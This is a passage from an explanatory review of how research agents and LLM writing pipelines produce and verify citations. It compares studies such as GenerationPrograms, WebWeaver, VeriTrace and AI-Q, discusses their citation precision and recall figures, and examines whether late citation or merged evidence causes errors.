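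A simpler explanation is that a short passage is a stricter test because it is less likely than a whole article to contain every detail in the sentence. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence as the passage or the one next to it. The model could use such details because Slobodkin and colleagues marked the selected passages inside the documents and left the surrounding text visible, so their experiment doesn't test what happens when a model sees only the passages.

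### Writing a program before writing a sentence

*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) restricts the writer more tightly. GPT-4o first writes a short computer program for each sentence of the answer. The program might fuse sentences 2 and 101 of the sources, with emphasis on where they differ. It can also paraphrase, shorten or exactly copy a sentence. Separate calls to the model then carry out each operation on the chosen sentences, and software cites every source sentence used.

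They compared this with GPT-4o citing documents as it wrote:

| | Citation precision | Citation recall | Sentences with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 948 factual questions, citing while writing | 67.3% | 63.2% | 25.8% |
| 948 factual questions, program first | 85.1% | 91.6% | 0% |
| 45 questions with long sources, citing while writing | 88.2% | 46.8% | 40.0% |
| 45 questions with long sources, program first | 99.2% | 91.1% | 0% |

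On the 45 questions, most of the citations were already sound without the program, but two in five sentences had no citation. Much of the gain in recall therefore probably came from adding missing citations rather than from preventing fabricated claims.

The answers themselves got slightly worse. On the factual questions, the score for matching reference answers fell from 44.0 to 41.0. Overlap with the reference answers fell further on the 45 questions. Wan and colleagues found smaller losses, though, when they used stronger language models or people as judges.

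The procedure also shows how often a model misstates a passage when it has almost nothing else to read. About 14% of the operations on the factual questions produced text that their input didn't support, as did 4.5% on the other set. Retrying failed operations lowered the rates only to about 12% and 3%. Each operation worked on only a few sentences, so these errors can't be explained by the model having too many pages to read. Some may be mistakes by the automatic judge, and others may come from the instructions in the program, which a model wrote after reading all the documents.

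### Evidence stores for long reports

A research agent has to do this with a hundred pages instead of ten passages. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Alibaba that stores its evidence outside the context. When it opens a page, a model extracts quotations and figures and gives them an ID number. The planner writes an outline that lists the relevant numbers under each section. The writer then loads the evidence for one section, writes it, and removes that evidence from the context before starting the next. With Claude Sonnet 4, an average run saved 112 pages and about 67,000 tokens of evidence, and produced a 26,000-token report.

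The researchers tested this way of writing by giving another version of the writer the entire store at once. Citation accuracy was 86.7% with the whole store and 93.4% with one section's evidence at a time, so working section by section halved the share of bad citations. This is good evidence that too much material causes some citation errors, since both writers could draw on the same kind of store. The more accurate reports were also substantially longer, which suggests that length alone doesn't cause citation errors, at least when the agent has enough evidence to fill the report.

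The result depends heavily on the model. With the same software, citation accuracy was 78.3% for a large Qwen3 model and only 25.0% for a small one. The small model couldn't follow the procedure, so a well-organised store of evidence did little to help it. Training it on several thousand example runs raised its accuracy to 85.9%.

The agent in *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) did less well, although it stores exact quotations. It saves each quotation with its address and a short summary, and no model rewrites the quotation afterwards. The writer sees only the quotations for its section. On the benchmark that Li, Guan and colleagues used, the agent's citation accuracy was 68.5% with a Qwen3.5 model and 73.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 75.0% for OpenAI's research agent and 78.3% for Gemini's.

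The order of the steps may explain part of this. VeriTrace's section planner reads summarised findings and a list of labels for the quotations, then uses them to compose the section's main points and assign two to five quotations to each. The writer receives the quotations themselves only after this planning. The agent therefore settles on a claim before any model compares it with the quotations' exact words, much as it would if it chose citations after writing. Assigning several quotations to one point also brings back the problem of merging documents.

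Zhao, Long and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't fully prevent citations from drifting away from their sources or early search results from biasing the report. They don't sort the failed citations by type, so we can't tell how many were misattributed and how many were attached to fabricated claims.

### Leaving the copying and checking to software

In 2025, Anthropic introduced Citations, a function that offers developers part of this procedure. The software splits the supplied documents into sentences before Claude reads them. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the software, rather than Claude, also extracts the quoted text, so every citation points to a real place in a supplied document. This should eliminate fabricated sources, in line with the table of predictions. The developer Simon Willison compares Citations to Deterministic Quoting, an earlier pattern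 by Matt Yeung in which software copies quotations unchanged.

The function guarantees only that each citation points to a real passage. Claude can still cite a passage that doesn't support its statement, or leave a statement uncited. Anthropic advises developers who use the function to extract data to check that each field has a citation, because the software doesn't ensure it. In the company's own tests, the function improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most custom-built alternatives. Outsiders can't see whether Claude chooses a passage before or after it words the claim, so the function isn't a clean test of the effect of choosing citations afterwards.

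Checking the claims themselves can have a much larger effect. *REPORT-OPS* (2026) describes a system that writes reports for supercomputing centres. The system plans each report around structured records of evidence, but without a final check only 40.6% of its claims had adequate support. When software blocked claims that lacked valid evidence, the figure rose to 90.1%. The share of reports that passed the overall quality test hardly changed (70.4% without the check and 68.6% with it).

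In that system, organising the evidence beforehand wasn't enough. The check also doesn't show that the model fabricated less, because blocking a bad claim raises the score as much as never writing it. A supercomputing centre's records are tidier than the web, so a similar check may work less well on a research agent.

### Two repairs to AI-Q

After tracing most of AI-Q's errors to its orchestrator, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes on 50 research questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages those notes cited, so each passage the orchestrator worked from came from one page, whereas the notes had combined several. The second kept the notes and added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations.

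| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which measure how much an average would typically vary between samples of questions. Both recall gains are about five points. If the averages were independent, the standard error of the difference between the original and the version with extracts would be about 5.7 points ($\sqrt{3.9^2+4.1^2}$), so chance could easily account for the gain. All versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a clearer result, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The precision gain from the extracts is nearly twice its standard error,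 which makes it somewhat stronger evidence.

If the improvement is real, it fits the idea that merging documents causes errors, since the extracts removed one round of merging. But adding a single sentence of instruction did as well on recall without removing a round. The researchers didn't trace the remaining errors after switching to extracts, so we don't know whether fabricated claims became rarer. They also didn't test the two changes together.

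They did trace the errors that remained after the added instruction. The orchestrator's share of all errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the share of its own errors that involved citations fell from 70% to 60%. Applying these shares to the recall figures gives a rough count for every 100 sentences that need a citation:

| Type of failure | Original | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's citation errors | 21 | 14 |
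| Orchestrator's hallucinations | 9 | 9 |
| Other agents' errors | 5 | 7 |

The instruction seems to have reduced missing or incomplete citations but left hallucinations about as common as before. The original mix of errors comes from only 20 questions, so these numbers could easily be off by a few. A model can follow an instruction to cite its notes, but it may not recognise which details have no source. More errors may have been traced to the other agents only because the tracing software stops at the first error it finds and now reached theirs more often.

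### Citing during writing or afterwards

A more direct way to test whether late citations cause errors is to change when the model cites. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B on four collections of questions and claims. In one condition, the model wrote the text and its citations together. In the other, it added citations to a finished draft. The table compares the versions that used ordinary retrieval:

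| Collection | Correctness: during | Correctness: afterwards | Coverage: during | Coverage: afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Correctness here combines the precision and recall of the citations against a reference list. Citing afterwards raised coverage in every collection but clearly lowered correctness in two. The trade-off was larger with more elaborate methods. On FEVER, the elaborate method that cited during writing reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, while the one that cited afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage.

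Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for most high-stakes uses and citing during writing where precision matters most. People who checked samples of the results found fabricated or out-of-collection citations slightly less often when citations were added afterwards (37% against 41%).

Some of the measurements are hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage as the share of reference citations that appear in the response, which sounds the same as recall, yet the elaborate method on FEVER has a recall of 88% and a coverage of 27%. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored 88.1% for correctness without retrieval and 34.0% with it. That result contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval improves citations across all the collections, and may be a scoring error.

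Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about fabricated claims. On FEVER, for example, the model that cited afterwards received a fixed statement and only had to find a source for it. The study also measured whether citations were correct, not whether they were faithful. Still, if late citation were the main cause of wrong links, we would expect correctness to fall in all four collections, but it barely changed in two.

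Once an answer is written, finding the true source of a claim is much harder than finding a source that fits it. Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o finished answers and asked it to identify the source sentences that people had marked as relevant. With an ordinary prompt, 9.5% of the sentences it named were right, and it found 7.7% of those marked. When it had to write a program that would reconstruct each sentence from the sources, the figures rose to 53.4% and 37.3%. So an agent that omits its citations while writing can recover only some of them later.

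### What the copied passages leave out

An exact quotation can mislead when it is taken out of context. The few errors that Hirsch and colleagues found in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's extracts were all of this kind. An agent that copies the utility's sentence about the 12 percent fall but not the one about the wet summer is no better off than an agent that read only the snippet.

Longer passages reduce this risk. In the small agent that Chaganti tested, showing the writer more of each source raised the share of cited claims that the sources supported from 37% to 58%, even when the researcher supplied the right sources. Slobodkin and colleagues found that extending each passage to the full sentence around it improved the automatic support score. But longer passages fill the context again, so the best length probably depends on how many sources a section needs.

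Selection can also drop a whole document, and Tian and colleagues point out that a system that selects passages first can fail before it writes anything. If the agent copies the utility's figure and leaves out a university study that found no effect, every remaining check will pass, because the quotation is exact, the sentence matches it and the link works. The preference for early and repeated evidence reported in DeepHalluBench could be especially harmful here, because the writer never sees what the selector rejected. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that audits also score whether a report shows conflicts between its sources. None of the experiments with copied passages measured how often contrary evidence was left out.

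Copying doesn't prevent false combinations either. If the planner puts the Eastmere and Westhaven passages in one sentence, the writer can still apply the 12 percent figure to apartment residents, even though both quotations passed the word-for-word check.
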